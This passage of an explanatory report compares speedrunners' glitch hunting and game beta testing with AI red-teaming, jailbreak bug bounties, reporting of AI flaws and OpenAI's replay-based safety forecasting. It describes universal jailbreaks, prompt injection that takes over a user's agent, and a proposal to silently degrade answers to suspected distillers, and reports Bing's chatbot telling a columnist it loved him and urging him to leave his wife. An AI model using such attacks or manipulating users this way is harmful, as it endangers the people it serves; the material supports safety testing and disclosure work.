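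Bans and evasion work in much the same way in games and AI services, but unauthorised distillation, unlike the game exploits, may involve no separate fault to fix. CCP could end the supply of free materials by correcting its reactor code. A model that answers a distiller's question is doing what it does for any customer, so the provider has to judge who is asking and why. The provider also can't take back the answers, which are already on another company's computers, much as CCP couldn't recover the real money from the ISK sales.

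The agencies therefore suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This could make the copied data less useful and give the distillers less reason to change accounts. But The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers too.

Anthropic had already faced a backlash over silently downgraded answers. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June that the company would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns. Disclosure also alerts real attackers that the provider has noticed them, but without it an innocent customer has no reason to appeal.

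## Studies of speedrunners and outside testers of AI

The EVE Online corporations kept their exploit secret because it made them money. Speedrunners usually publish the glitches they find, which leaves an unusually open record of how outsiders find faults. Outsiders also test AI models, some for fun and some for rewards from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How speedrunners find glitches

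Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025), in *We Call This Controller Skip*, report that the leaderboard website speedrun.com hosts more than 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users. Each game's community sets its own rules, often by poll, and runners must upload a video to get onto the leaderboard. Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks (2021), in *Automating Speedrun Routing*, describe the most popular categories. "Any%" runs allow almost any way of reaching the ending, "100%" runs require every objective, and "glitchless" runs ban glitches.

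Players and scholars disagree about what counts as a glitch. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, the hero moves faster backwards than forwards. Groß and colleagues treat walking backwards as a clever use of the intended controls, but they would call walking through a wall a glitch.

Players discover many glitches by accident, sometimes after repeating an action over and over in case something goes wrong. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Barrier Skip in The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker. Players suspected the trick was possible, but it took years for someone to do it by accident and more years for anyone to reproduce it. Other glitch hunters start from an isolated report of a glitch and reverse-engineer the game to work out what could have caused it. They also try techniques that worked in other games, since games often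 share an engine.

Some tricks require a button press on exactly the right frame. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames a second, so the player has about 17 milliseconds to press the button. In a tool-assisted speedrun, a person writes out the button presses in advance and software plays them back with perfect timing. Players build these runs frame by frame and notice small oddities as they work that nobody would see in normal play. Players once thought many Super Mario Bros. tricks were possible only with tools, but have since learned to do some of them by hand.

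Cook and colleagues tried to automate part of the search with a program that pressed random buttons in a practice version of the platform game Celeste Classic. The game's spikes kill only players who are moving towards them, so a player can jump up through them from below. The program rediscovered this trick after a short series of runs. But the researchers had placed the program in a level built for practising the trick, and they point out that rediscovering a known glitch isn't the same as finding a new one. One of the game developers surveyed in 2022 had made much the same complaint about automated testing.

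### Glitches in four Super Mario games

Forward and colleagues wanted to know whether speedrunners exploit the same kinds of mistake that cause trouble in other software. They took 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, covering three 2D games (Super Mario Bros. from 1985, Super Mario Bros. 3 from 1988 and Super Mario World from 1990) and one 3D game, Super Mario 64, from 1996. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the first three games. For Super Mario 64, they relied on other people's demonstrations because they weren't skilled enough to perform the glitches themselves.

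The researchers then matched each glitch to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of mistakes that lead to software faults, or created a new entry if none fit. The table groups the results into broader categories.

| Type of weakness | Glitches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 107 | 45% |
| Handling of errors and unusual situations | 46 | 19% |
| Checking and storage of input | 42 | 18% |
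| Code quality | 21 | 9% |
| Environment, which here means the layout of levels | 20 | 8% |
| Misuse of another part of the program | 1 | under 1% |

A game's state is everything it keeps track of at a given moment, such as where Mario is and whether a race has started. Time and state faults occur when the game updates its state in the wrong order or fails to update part of it. In Super Mario Bros. 3, for example, a player who uses a magic whistle to leave a boat can walk on the sea after arriving somewhere else, apparently because the game fails to cancel Mario's ability to cross water.

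A race in Super Mario 64 shows how a fault of this type works. Mario has to beat a character called Koopa the Quick to a flagpole, and a player can win in zero seconds:

1. Mario passes close to Koopa while in the air, which triggers the race.
2. The game waits for Mario to land before it starts the timer.
3. The player fires Mario from one cannon to the next, so that he crosses the level without landing.
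4. Mario lands at the flagpole. The timer starts, and the race ends immediately.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The game checks that Mario is near Koopa, but acts on the result much later, when it is no longer true. A second check when Mario lands would probably prevent the glitch. A tester who always starts the race from the ground would never see it.

Seven weaknesses had no entry in the standard list. Together they account for 58 of the glitches, or about a quarter.

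| New weakness | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Badly defined boundary | 20 | Mario jumps off a boundary wall onto a roof he shouldn't be able to reach |
| Correct but surprising behaviour | 14 | Mario runs too far ahead in a scrolling level and dies after entering a pipe |
| Limit on the number of objects | 9 | An enemy is invisible because the game has no room to load its image |
| Leaving a state too early | 5 | Mario gets off a shell at once and the level's music restarts |
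| Wrongly shared behaviour | 5 | A flying bullet behaves like a lift |
| Bad correction of an impossible state | 3 | The game tries to push Mario out of a wall and pushes him through another |
| Failure to check a condition again | 2 | A growing vine stops when it goes off the screen |

Forward and colleagues think most of these weaknesses could occur in other software. An office program, for instance, can show correct but surprising behaviour when it works as its programmers intended but confuses its users. Badly defined boundaries are probably specific to software with a space to move around in, such as games and virtual reality.

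Input faults made up 50% of the glitches in Super Mario Bros. and 5% in Super Mario 64, while the share of time and state faults rose from 28% to 54%. The researchers suggest that experience and better programming languages removed the simple mistakes, while larger games created more interactions that could go wrong. Super Mario Bros. has about 8,000 lines of code, and a reconstruction of Super Mario 64 has more than 600,000.

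Part of this change may come from how the researchers divided the work. One of them initially classified the glitches in the three older games, and another classified those in Super Mario 64. The time-of-check category appears 17 times in Super Mario 64 and never in the older games, while the similar "failure to check a condition again" appears only in the older ones. The team discussed the categories until everyone agreed, but the two researchers may still have described similar faults differently. Super Mario 64 also supplied almost half of the glitches, and without it the share of time and state faults would be 37%.

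The researchers inferred each cause from what happened on screen, without looking at the games' code. They worked from a list of glitches that fans thought worth recording. Cook and colleagues note that a glitch can be very useful to a speedrunner and hardly matter to a QA team. Faults that matter to a QA team can also be of little use to a speedrunner. Wrong information was the most common fault listed in the update notes that Truelove and colleagues studied, but a wrong item description rarely saves a speedrunner time. The 45% therefore describes the known glitches in these four games, not faults in games generally. The researchers have since started studying Pokémon games, according to the University of Bristol's *Super Mario hackers' tricks could protect software from bugs, study finds*.

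### How speedrunning records improve

Players keep improving their times for decades, but the improvements get smaller. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 world records in 25 speedrunning categories. If R_t is the t-th record in a category, their model is

log log(R_t / R_(t+1)) = α + β·log t + random variation

Without the random variation, this is the same as

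log(R_t / R_(t+1)) = e^α · t^β

For small improvements, the left side is close to the percentage by which the new record beats the old one. The right side is a power law, in which the improvement depends on the record's number raised to a fixed power. For the first 50 records in each category, the average estimates were α = −2.48 and β = −0.93. With these values, the first improvement is typically about 8%, the tenth about 1% and the fortieth about 0.3%.

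Individual records vary a lot around this trend. When the model predicts an improvement of 1%, the 95% range runs from about 0.14% to 7%. Over eight weeks, the model's average error was still lower than that of a forecast that nothing would change (3.17% compared with 3.99%).

The timing of records suggests that players do more than repeat the same attempt until they get lucky. If they only repeated it, a record in the best 10% of attempts would take about ten tries to beat, a record in the best 5% would take about 20, and the wait would keep growing. In the data, the time between records stays roughly constant or grows slowly. More attempts, better technique and new glitches could all contribute to this, but the study can't separate their effects. For the same reason, the shrinking improvements don't show that a game is running out of glitches. Progress in a few categories sped up suddenly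 after a slow period, which the model doesn't explain.

Erdil and Sevilla also applied their method to AI benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. Improvements there shrank more slowly, with β at about −0.5, and they concluded that most benchmarks were far from their limits. AI models have since largely solved many benchmarks, including some that were still hard in 2025, so there was plenty of room for improvement, and the forecast is now mainly of historical interest.

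### Why people look for faults

According to Backus, speedrunning meets players' psychological needs to master a skill and belong to a community. The six players Backus interviewed, all graduate students in the same department, accepted glitches in speedruns because they don't harm anyone else's game. Some complained that a studio had made a game more boring by fixing a fun bug. Some thought players had a duty to each other to report bugs, while others thought finding bugs was the developer's job because players had already paid for the game.

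People who attack AI models for fun give similar reasons. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The interviewees included security professionals, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, although some also wanted to prevent harm.

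The interviewees worked by hand, tried to find the limits of a model, and borrowed heavily from one another. Some shared so many examples online that AI developers used their collections to find weaknesses. One was anxious not to take credit for other people's discoveries. The interviewees had little theory to guide them, and one compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete". Speedrunners hunt for glitches in much the same way, through a mixture of accident, repetition and shared notes.

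Inie and colleagues conclude that red teaming is non-malicious, but this follows partly from how they chose and defined their subject. They first approached the people who posted most in public discussions and then asked them to recommend others, so anyone who kept a jailbreak secret to misuse it was unlikely to be included. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees probably wouldn't have admitted to breaking the law. They also held the interviews when companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models, so we can learn little from them about people who are now paid to do this work.

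### Where testers can report AI flaws

Many AI companies don't tell outsiders how to report a problem. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Companies most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) from their policies.

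These exclusions leave a gap much like the one in speedrunners' lists. Hobbyists look for whatever interests them, and companies offer rewards for the flaws they fear most. Neither group has much reason to look for ordinary wrong answers, even though many more users may encounter them.

Testers can also have trouble finding the right place to report a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight shared information with other organisations.

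Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and they think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media. Some flaws also affect many models, and a tester has to report them separately to each company.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a shared form for reporting flaws. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail, so as a compromise the form asks a few questions about the type of flaw and then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are compulsory. The tester can download the finished report or send it to several developers and databases at once. This could save a lot of duplicated work, but a developer still has to decide whether to fix the flaw.

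### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI separates its public bug bounty for safety problems from its private one for biological weapons risks. The public programme, which opened in March, covers problems such as an AI agent that a stranger can trick into leaking its user's private data (OpenAI, 2026). Reports must show real potential for harm. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and the rules specifically exclude those that only make a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. The programme runs on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, according to SecurityWeek, and pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

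The private programme pays much more and rewards universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with one prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions and required testers to keep all their prompts and findings secret. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must describe their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These announcements don't include the number of participants or their findings.

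Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early programme for universal jailbreaks of its unreleased safeguards. In another test, 183 active participants attacked a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous content. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total over two months, or about 16 hours each.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak its model for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says a later programme for Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak. The company opened its separate bounty for security flaws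 to the public in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026).

The February prizes averaged $162 per participant, and most participants got nothing, so money alone probably doesn't explain why so many people took part. Curiosity, reputation and the challenge may also matter, as they do in speedrunning.

Red teamers who tested a newer version of the classifiers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. Anthropic reports that they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the newer version is hard to break, but later attacks could succeed more often than once in 198,000 attempts, because anyone who learns of a working method can reuse it.

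### A target that changes

Speedrunners usually compete on a specific version of a game, so a discovery stays useful for as long as people play that version. In September 2023, 38 years after Super Mario Bros. came out, a player set a new record using knowledge other players had built up over decades. Barrier Skip took years of work by people who could keep returning to exactly the same program.

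AI testers have much less time. OpenAI began taking applications for the GPT-5.5 bounty on 23 April 2026 and set 27 July, about three months later, as the last day of testing, after which only GPT-5.6 would count. A method that worked on GPT-5.5 may fail on its successor, so somebody has to test it again. AI testing is therefore more like finding exploits in a live game such as ARC Raiders, where developers keep releasing fixes, than like speedrunning a Mario cartridge.

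Old discoveries can stay useful because developers can try them on every new version. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If exactly 1% of attempts still succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower if the same wording always fails.

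### Proof that a flaw is real

A speedrunner can prove a glitch by recording the exact button presses. If someone plays them back on the same version from the same starting point, the game should do the same thing. A video is weaker evidence because it shows what happened but not why. In Super Mario 64, one player finished a level thanks to what people believe was a cosmic ray changing a single bit in the game's memory. Players have a video of it, but nobody can repeat it with the controller.

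AI testers often have a similar problem, because the same prompt can work once and then fail. To address this, OpenAI requires testers who report that outside text can take over a user's AI agent to show that the attack works at least 50% of the time.

A few attempts can't show this reliably. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time, too rarely to qualify. In ten attempts, it has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. In 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least 50 times falls to about 3%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a tester should make.

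The threshold probably spares OpenAI's staff many reports that they couldn't reproduce, but it also excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works only 1% of the time would fall well below it, yet a criminal who used that attack against a million people's agents would succeed about 10,000 times. A better rule might combine the success rate with the number of people an attacker could reach and the harm to each person.

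Testers and developers also have to agree on what counts as success. Everyone can see when Mario reaches the end of the game, but for a jailbreak, somebody with the right expertise has to decide whether the answer would really help a person cause harm. Bounties with a fixed list of questions make that decision easier, but they cover only those questions.

### Publishing a discovery

Speedrunning communities are so effective because players publish what they find. One player notices something odd, another works out the cause, and a third finds a use for it. In an offline game this harms nobody, and a glitch video may even make the game more popular. Inie and colleagues describe the same kind of cooperation among early AI red teamers, who posted their jailbreaks for others to copy and improve.

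This was fairly harmless while most jailbreaks only made a chatbot say something silly or offensive. But the first person to use a method for getting help with a biological weapon could do enormous damage before the developer responds, so OpenAI has a good reason to keep such findings secret.

Secrecy also prevents other testers from building on a discovery and outsiders from checking whether the developer fixed it. Speedrunners routinely try a glitch from one game in another, and an AI jailbreak can likewise work on models from several companies. If the tester may tell only the company that paid the reward, the other companies' models may remain vulnerable. Paying only the first person to succeed also gives testers a reason not to share partial results with one another.

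Developers could reduce these drawbacks by sharing dangerous findings privately with other affected companies, which the form that Longpre and colleagues designed would make easier. They could then publish the number of testers, the hours worked and the number of serious flaws without revealing any method. Anthropic's figures show that a company can publish at least some of this information.

### Legal protection for testers

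A speedrunner who breaks an old game at home affects only their own copy. The usual risk is that the community will reject the run for breaking its rules, such as speedrun.com's ban on tampering with the hardware. An AI tester normally works on a system running on a company's computers, and may have to break the company's usage rules to show that someone can. An automatic detection system can flag this as an attack, and the tester could lose their account or even face a lawsuit.

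A company can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Testers can't rely on such a promise from the 36% of companies that have no disclosure policy. Even a clear promise binds only the company that makes it. For example, OpenAI requires people who test connections between its products and outside services to obey those services' terms as well.

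No company can permit testers to break criminal law. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, because a tester who produces or sends an illegal image as proof may commit a crime even if they meant to help. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave guidance on such material. Their own reporting form includes such guidance. Testers need it before they start, since they may not see a warning on a reporting form until after they have created the image.

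Anonymous reporting gives testers some protection where the law or a company's policy is unclear. But the developer can't ask follow-up questions as easily, which is a particular problem when a flaw appears only some of the time.

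## Evidence that beta testers differ from launch users

Beta testers are often different people from launch players, and even the same people may play differently once their progress counts. A studio that treats a beta test as a preview of launch assumes that play will stay the same, much as Bishop and Bloomfield's reliability bound assumes that people keep using a program in the same way.

### Four sources of difference

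People who volunteer to test an unfinished game tend to be fans of the studio or the genre, and choosing among them at random removes only part of this bias. When Valve planned a beta for a second version of its card game Artifact, it told applicants that selection would be "mostly random" but gave priority to people who had bought the original game, according to Out of Cards' *Valve Announces Artifact Beta 2.0*. A random draw from past buyers leaves out everyone who considered the original and decided not to buy it.

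Beta testers may also have different motives from launch users. Studios often erase beta progress before launch, so a player who finds a way to copy gold during a beta gains little by using it and could profit much more by keeping quiet until launch. This is a guess, and it would be hard to confirm because a player who successfully saved an exploit would have no reason to admit it. Other testers may want to stay on good terms with the studio. Margaris writes in *How (Not) To Handle Player Feedback* that some of Artifact's testers had vested interests in both the game and Valve, which would make it harder for them to tell the studio that its game isn't fun.

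The number of people playing at once also matters. Ultima Online, a role-playing game launched in September 1997, supported about 250 simultaneous players in its alpha test, according to Ultima Codex's *The Making of Ultima Online* (2012). The developers then rewrote the server to hold up to 3,000. That increased the number of pairs who might trade, fight or get in each other's way about 145 times, from about 31,000 to 4.5 million. The rewrite also divided the map among several machines, and most of the game's later item-copying bugs relied on timing errors at the borders between them. The alpha test couldn't have revealed these bugs because the borders didn't exist yet.

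Some testers stay much longer than others. If 60 of 100 testers dislike a game and quit after two hours, while the other 40 enjoy it and play for 100 hours each, 97% of the recorded play comes from that 40. Telemetry from this beta would look very encouraging unless someone also counted the testers who quit.

### Early access games on Steam

Early access is a form of beta test that people usually pay to join. Since 2013, Steam has let developers sell games labelled as unfinished while they keep working on them. *An empirical study of early access games on the Steam platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2017) found that 1,182 of the 8,025 games on Steam in March 2016 had used this model. Of these, 396 had already left early access, so the study could compare the periods during and after early access.

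| Median across games | During early access | After early access |
|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | 11 days | 15 days |
| Forum posts per owner | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Share of reviews that were positive | 88% | 69% |

Of the games that had left early access, 89% were rated at least as highly during it as afterward. The typical share of negative reviews rose from 12% during early access to 31% afterward. A randomly chosen early rating would be higher than a randomly chosen later one roughly 73% of the time.

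Owners wrote fewer reviews during early access, but the difference was negligible. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers compared early access with each game's whole lifetime, which includes early access. Owners apparently preferred to raise problems in the forums, where developers could read their complaints without the game's score falling.

The ratings have several possible explanations. Lin and colleagues think early buyers are probably more tolerant, but they also suggest that developers who choose early access may be good at keeping players happy.

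Price could explain some of the drop, since 91 games became more expensive after early access. But higher prices can't explain all of it, because 145 paid games kept the same median price and 95 were free throughout, together about 60% of the games. The study doesn't give separate ratings for the games whose prices stayed the same, which would have helped check this.

Expectations probably matter more. The early access label warns buyers about bugs and missing features, and a player who forgives a crash in an unfinished game may resent the same crash in a finished one, so even the same person might rate the same game lower after release.

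The game itself also changes, sometimes for the worse. Of the games that had been out of early access for at least a year, 29% released all of that year's updates in the first three months, so later buyers may have found a game that its developer had mostly stopped improving. In an extreme case, Double Fine Productions took its space station game Spacebase DF-9 out of early access in October 2014 without many of the planned features, because sales no longer covered the cost of development. More than three quarters of its reviews were negative. However, update frequency during early access had practically no correlation with a game's rating, so neglect may not explain much of the general pattern.

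A studio could separate the effect of expectations from other causes by giving the same build to two random groups of new players and telling only one group that it was unfinished. Nobody did this for the games on Steam. Whatever the cause, their early ratings usually fell later.

### Why Ultima Online ran out of sheep

Ultima Online's designers wanted its animals to form an ecology. Wolves ate rabbits and deer, and a dragon that couldn't find enough deer might wander into a village and attack people, which gave players a reason to hunt it. The popular account of what went wrong is that players killed everything before the system could restore its balance. *Free Markets and Ecosystem Simulation* (Tauber, 2004) attributes this account to "Richard", apparently Richard Garriott, the game's creator.

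In *Did players destroy the UO ecology?*, Koster, the game's original lead designer, rejects much of that story. He describes two separate failures, only one of which the players caused.

The failure that players didn't cause was a shortage of computing power. Every animal kept searching for nearby food and working out how to reach it. The team first made the searches less frequent, then put animals to sleep whenever no player was nearby. Koster explains in *UO’s resource system, part 2* that this second change alone ruined the large-scale ecology, because a food chain can't work if most of the animals are asleep.

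The other failure came from the game's closed economy:

1. The game contained a fixed quantity of each resource, such as wool, and every new sheep used up some of the wool in a central bank.
2. Players killed sheep and made the wool into shirts, because practice improved their tailoring skill whether or not anyone wanted a shirt.
3. They hoarded the shirts or sold them very slowly, so the wool didn't return to the bank.
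4. When the bank ran out of wool, it couldn't produce more sheep.

*The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) describes a character who had more than 10,000 identical shirts at home. The designers added more resources, but players hoarded those too. The designers eventually abandoned the closed-loop economy and had the game create new resources from nothing at a fairly constant rate.

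A small, short test could easily have missed this. If the bank starts with R units of wool and each of n players hoards h units a day, the wool runs out after R/(n·h) days. If the bank starts with a million units and each player hoards 20 a day, 250 players would empty it in 200 days, and 3,000 players would empty it in about 17. A month-long test with 250 players would use only 15% of the wool and show no shortage.

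These figures are invented. In reality, the ecology was in the alpha, and the team removed it during the beta, after an engineer who disliked the system had rewritten it. Some features that had worked in the alpha had stopped working by then. The case is therefore better evidence of how a small test differs from a larger one than of how a beta differs from a launch.

Simpson doesn't say when the closed economy collapsed, and its history is harder to interpret because players had found a way to copy gold, which caused enormous inflation in the game's early months. One designer told Simpson that counterfeiting had "destroyed the 'experiment'", so the team never learned how well the original economy would have worked. But the hoarding problem doesn't depend on gold, and *UO's resource system, part 3* (Koster, 2006) concludes that renewable resources can't be in a closed loop if players can hoard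 them. Koster recalled in Ultima Codex's *Raph Koster on Ultima Online's Influence* (2017) that nobody had designed a simulated economy for thousands of simultaneous players before.

### Artifact and its expert testers

Valve released Artifact in November 2018 after a long private beta. It had one of the best-known game designers, Richard Garfield, who created the card game Magic: The Gathering. The game peaked at more than 60,000 simultaneous players, but that number halved the next day and again the day after, according to PC Gamer's *Why did Artifact fail, and what can Valve do to save it?*. By the following March it had just over 200. Chalk reported in *Valve wants a do-over with Artifact* that Valve called this its largest ever discrepancy between how it expected players to receive a game and what happened.

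At one point before launch, Artifact's testers all came from the community around Dota 2, the Valve game that Artifact is based on, according to Minotti's *Valve sees Artifact's mixed debut as a challenge to change minds*. Valve's Jeep Barnett said they first asked why Valve was making a card game but were won over within a few rounds. By November the beta also included professional players of rival card games, according to PC Gamer's *We played Artifact's new mode (and Valve kicked our asses)*. One of these professionals was winning about 80% of his games in one mode. Garfield wasn't worried, because he wanted a game of skill and expected the gap to narrow as people learned the basics.

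In *Artifact What Went Wrong*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes taking part in Artifact's beta. He and seven others learned the game over several days at Valve's offices, where its makers were available to explain it. All eight enjoyed it. Someone who downloads a game at home after work gets no such help, and Mowshowitz lists complexity first among ten reasons the game failed.

But some warning signs were visible before launch, even among experts, so it would be too simple to blame the testers' expertise. Several professional Magic players also found Artifact too complicated and gave up, including one whom Mowshowitz faced in a beta tournament. OSNews' *How Artifact became Valve's biggest failure* reports that a couple of weeks before launch, the card player Sean "Swim" Huguenard doubted that Valve could release the game as it was.

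How the beta was set up may have mattered more than who was in it. Valve gave the testers every card in the game, while launch players had to pay $20 for a starting set and buy any others they wanted. The testers could try the strongest decks, but they couldn't learn how it felt to play with a small collection or whether the market for cards would work. As Mowshowitz points out, the economy wasn't tested until launch day. Adding novices to the beta wouldn't have fixed this if they had received every card too.

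Valve did learn something from a wider audience shortly before release. When it lifted the private beta's secrecy rules, it got so many complaints about missing features that it admitted underestimating interest in them, according to Gamepur. One missing feature was drafting cards with friends, which Valve had planned to add after launch but then moved up. But Valve had delayed the wider beta until nine days before release, which bit-tech considered too late for feedback to have much effect.

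Kotaku Australia reported that Garfield blamed the unpopular revenue model, the lack of community tools and short-term goals, and a wave of hostile ratings. PC Gamer noted that many of those who left had already accepted the price, which suggests that cost wasn't the only problem. With so many plausible causes and a single launch, nobody can say how much a more ordinary group of testers would have helped. Valve selected testers for the second version mostly at random, but still stopped developing it in March 2021, according to *Valve Gives Up On The Artifact Reboot* (Tack, 2021). By then, the game also had a bad reputation.

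### Operational profiles

Software engineers' standard way to describe the gap between testing and use is the operational profile, which John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, set out in 1993. The profile is a complete list of the operations a system performs, with the probability of each (StickyMinds, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*). In an example from Musa (1999), fax calls make up 15% of the operations of a telephone system called Fone Follower. If testers follow the profile, 15% of their test operations will be fax calls, and the failure rate they measure should be close to the rate customers experience.

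The same reasoning applies to groups of users. Suppose experts hit a failure in one of every 1,000 sessions of a game and novices in one of every 50, perhaps because novices click on things experts have learned to avoid.

| | Failure rate | Share of beta sessions | Share of launch sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.1% | 80% | 20% |
| Novices | 2% | 20% | 80% |

The overall failure rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares:

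beta: 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

launch: 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.62%

Failures become more than three times as common at launch even though the software hasn't changed. A studio that recorded each tester's experience could have predicted this increase from the beta by reweighting, which means measuring the failure rate separately for each of the two experience groups and then weighting each rate by that group's share of launch users.

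Reweighting can't make up for a small sample. In a beta with 10,000 sessions, novices would play 2,000 and have about 40 failures, which is enough to place the launch rate between roughly 1.1% and 2.1%. If novices played only 1% of the sessions, the studio would have 100 novice sessions, with a 13% chance that none of them failed. In that case, giving novices a weight of 80% would still add nothing to the estimated launch rate.

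It therefore makes sense to recruit more novices than a beta would normally attract, then weight the results to correct for their numbers. Angell and colleagues apply the same principle in their importance sampling of harmful chatbot answers.

### When reweighting fails

If the beta has no novices, the studio has no novice results to reweight. It knows only that experts will contribute 0.02 percentage points to the launch failure rate. Novices could in principle contribute anything from zero to 80 points, and any narrower estimate has to come from outside the beta.

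A missing use causes the same problem as a missing group of users. About six months after launch, Ultima Online added automated vendors that sold players' goods and that thieves couldn't rob. At first, each vendor's fee depended on the resources in its stock, not on the player's asking price. Simpson describes how players used the vendors as safe-deposit boxes by setting prices so high that nobody would buy. The designers fixed this by basing the fee on the asking price. An operational profile for vendors would have listed buying and selling, and reweighting those two uses could not have predicted storage.

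Reweighting also assumes that novices in a beta behave like novices at launch. Novices who volunteer for a beta may be more patient or better informed than those who wait for launch. If launch novices had failures in one of every 25 sessions instead of one in 50, the overall failure rate at launch would be 3.22%, about twice the reweighted estimate. The studio could reduce this error by dividing players into narrower groups, for example by how many similar games they have played, but some differences won't appear in any record.

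The hardest cases are those where players affect one another. Counting each hoarder in a small Ultima Online test as twelve people would give a fair estimate of how many shirts 3,000 players would make, but it wouldn't reproduce a forest with no sheep left, because each player's experience depends on what everyone else has taken. To find problems like this, studios need to test with realistic numbers of players, or at least simulate them.

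### How chatbot use changes after release

The mechanism is largely the same for AI models, because a chatbot's failure rate also depends on who uses it and what they ask for. If anything, its operational profile is harder to write down than a telephone system's limited set of operations, because people can ask a chatbot for almost anything.

The user profile also keeps changing after launch. In a study OpenAI published in September 2025, Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first few months after ChatGPT's release to 48% by June 2025. A test set that matched ChatGPT's early users would have been a poor match for its later ones. The same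 concern applies to replay tests on older conversations.

Changes in usage can reverse. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. In August 2025, handing over was slightly more common, at 49% against 47%. By November, according to the company's Economic Index report of January 2026, working together led by 52% to 45%, so a developer that had extended the earlier trend would have been wrong within three months. Anthropic had added features such as memory in the meantime, which may have changed the product's operational profile.

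When Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, it learned of uses its testing had missed. The company had tested the chatbot mainly as a way to search, but some early users held very long conversations with it. In one that lasted about two hours, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. A week after the launch, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke responses in a tone the company hadn't intended. It also acknowledged that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

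Most feedback on the chatbot's answers was positive, and by Microsoft's count only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. An average over all conversations would therefore have hidden the problem. If the tests included no long conversations, reweighting the results couldn't have revealed it either.

Microsoft couldn't quickly make the model reliable in long conversations, so ten days after opening the preview it limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. This brought use closer to what the company had tested, much as a studio might disable a broken feature. Releasing a model only to approved organisations works on a similar principle. The limit also ended harmless long conversations, and after users complained, Microsoft began to raise it within days.

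## Replaying recorded conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

A company that already runs a chatbot can reduce the risk of surprises like Bing's by testing how its next model would reply in conversations people have had with the current one. OpenAI's forecasting method, Deployment Simulation, is based on this idea. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked how well its forecasts matched what happened after release.

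### How the forecast works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The new model writes its own reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
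4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, settle the grading instructions and measure how many replies show each kind. That share is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers grade real conversations under the same instructions and compare the results with the forecast.

The fifth step is unusual. If a model refuses 95% of a list of dangerous requests, that score doesn't predict how often customers will get a dangerous answer, so nobody can check it against what happens after release.

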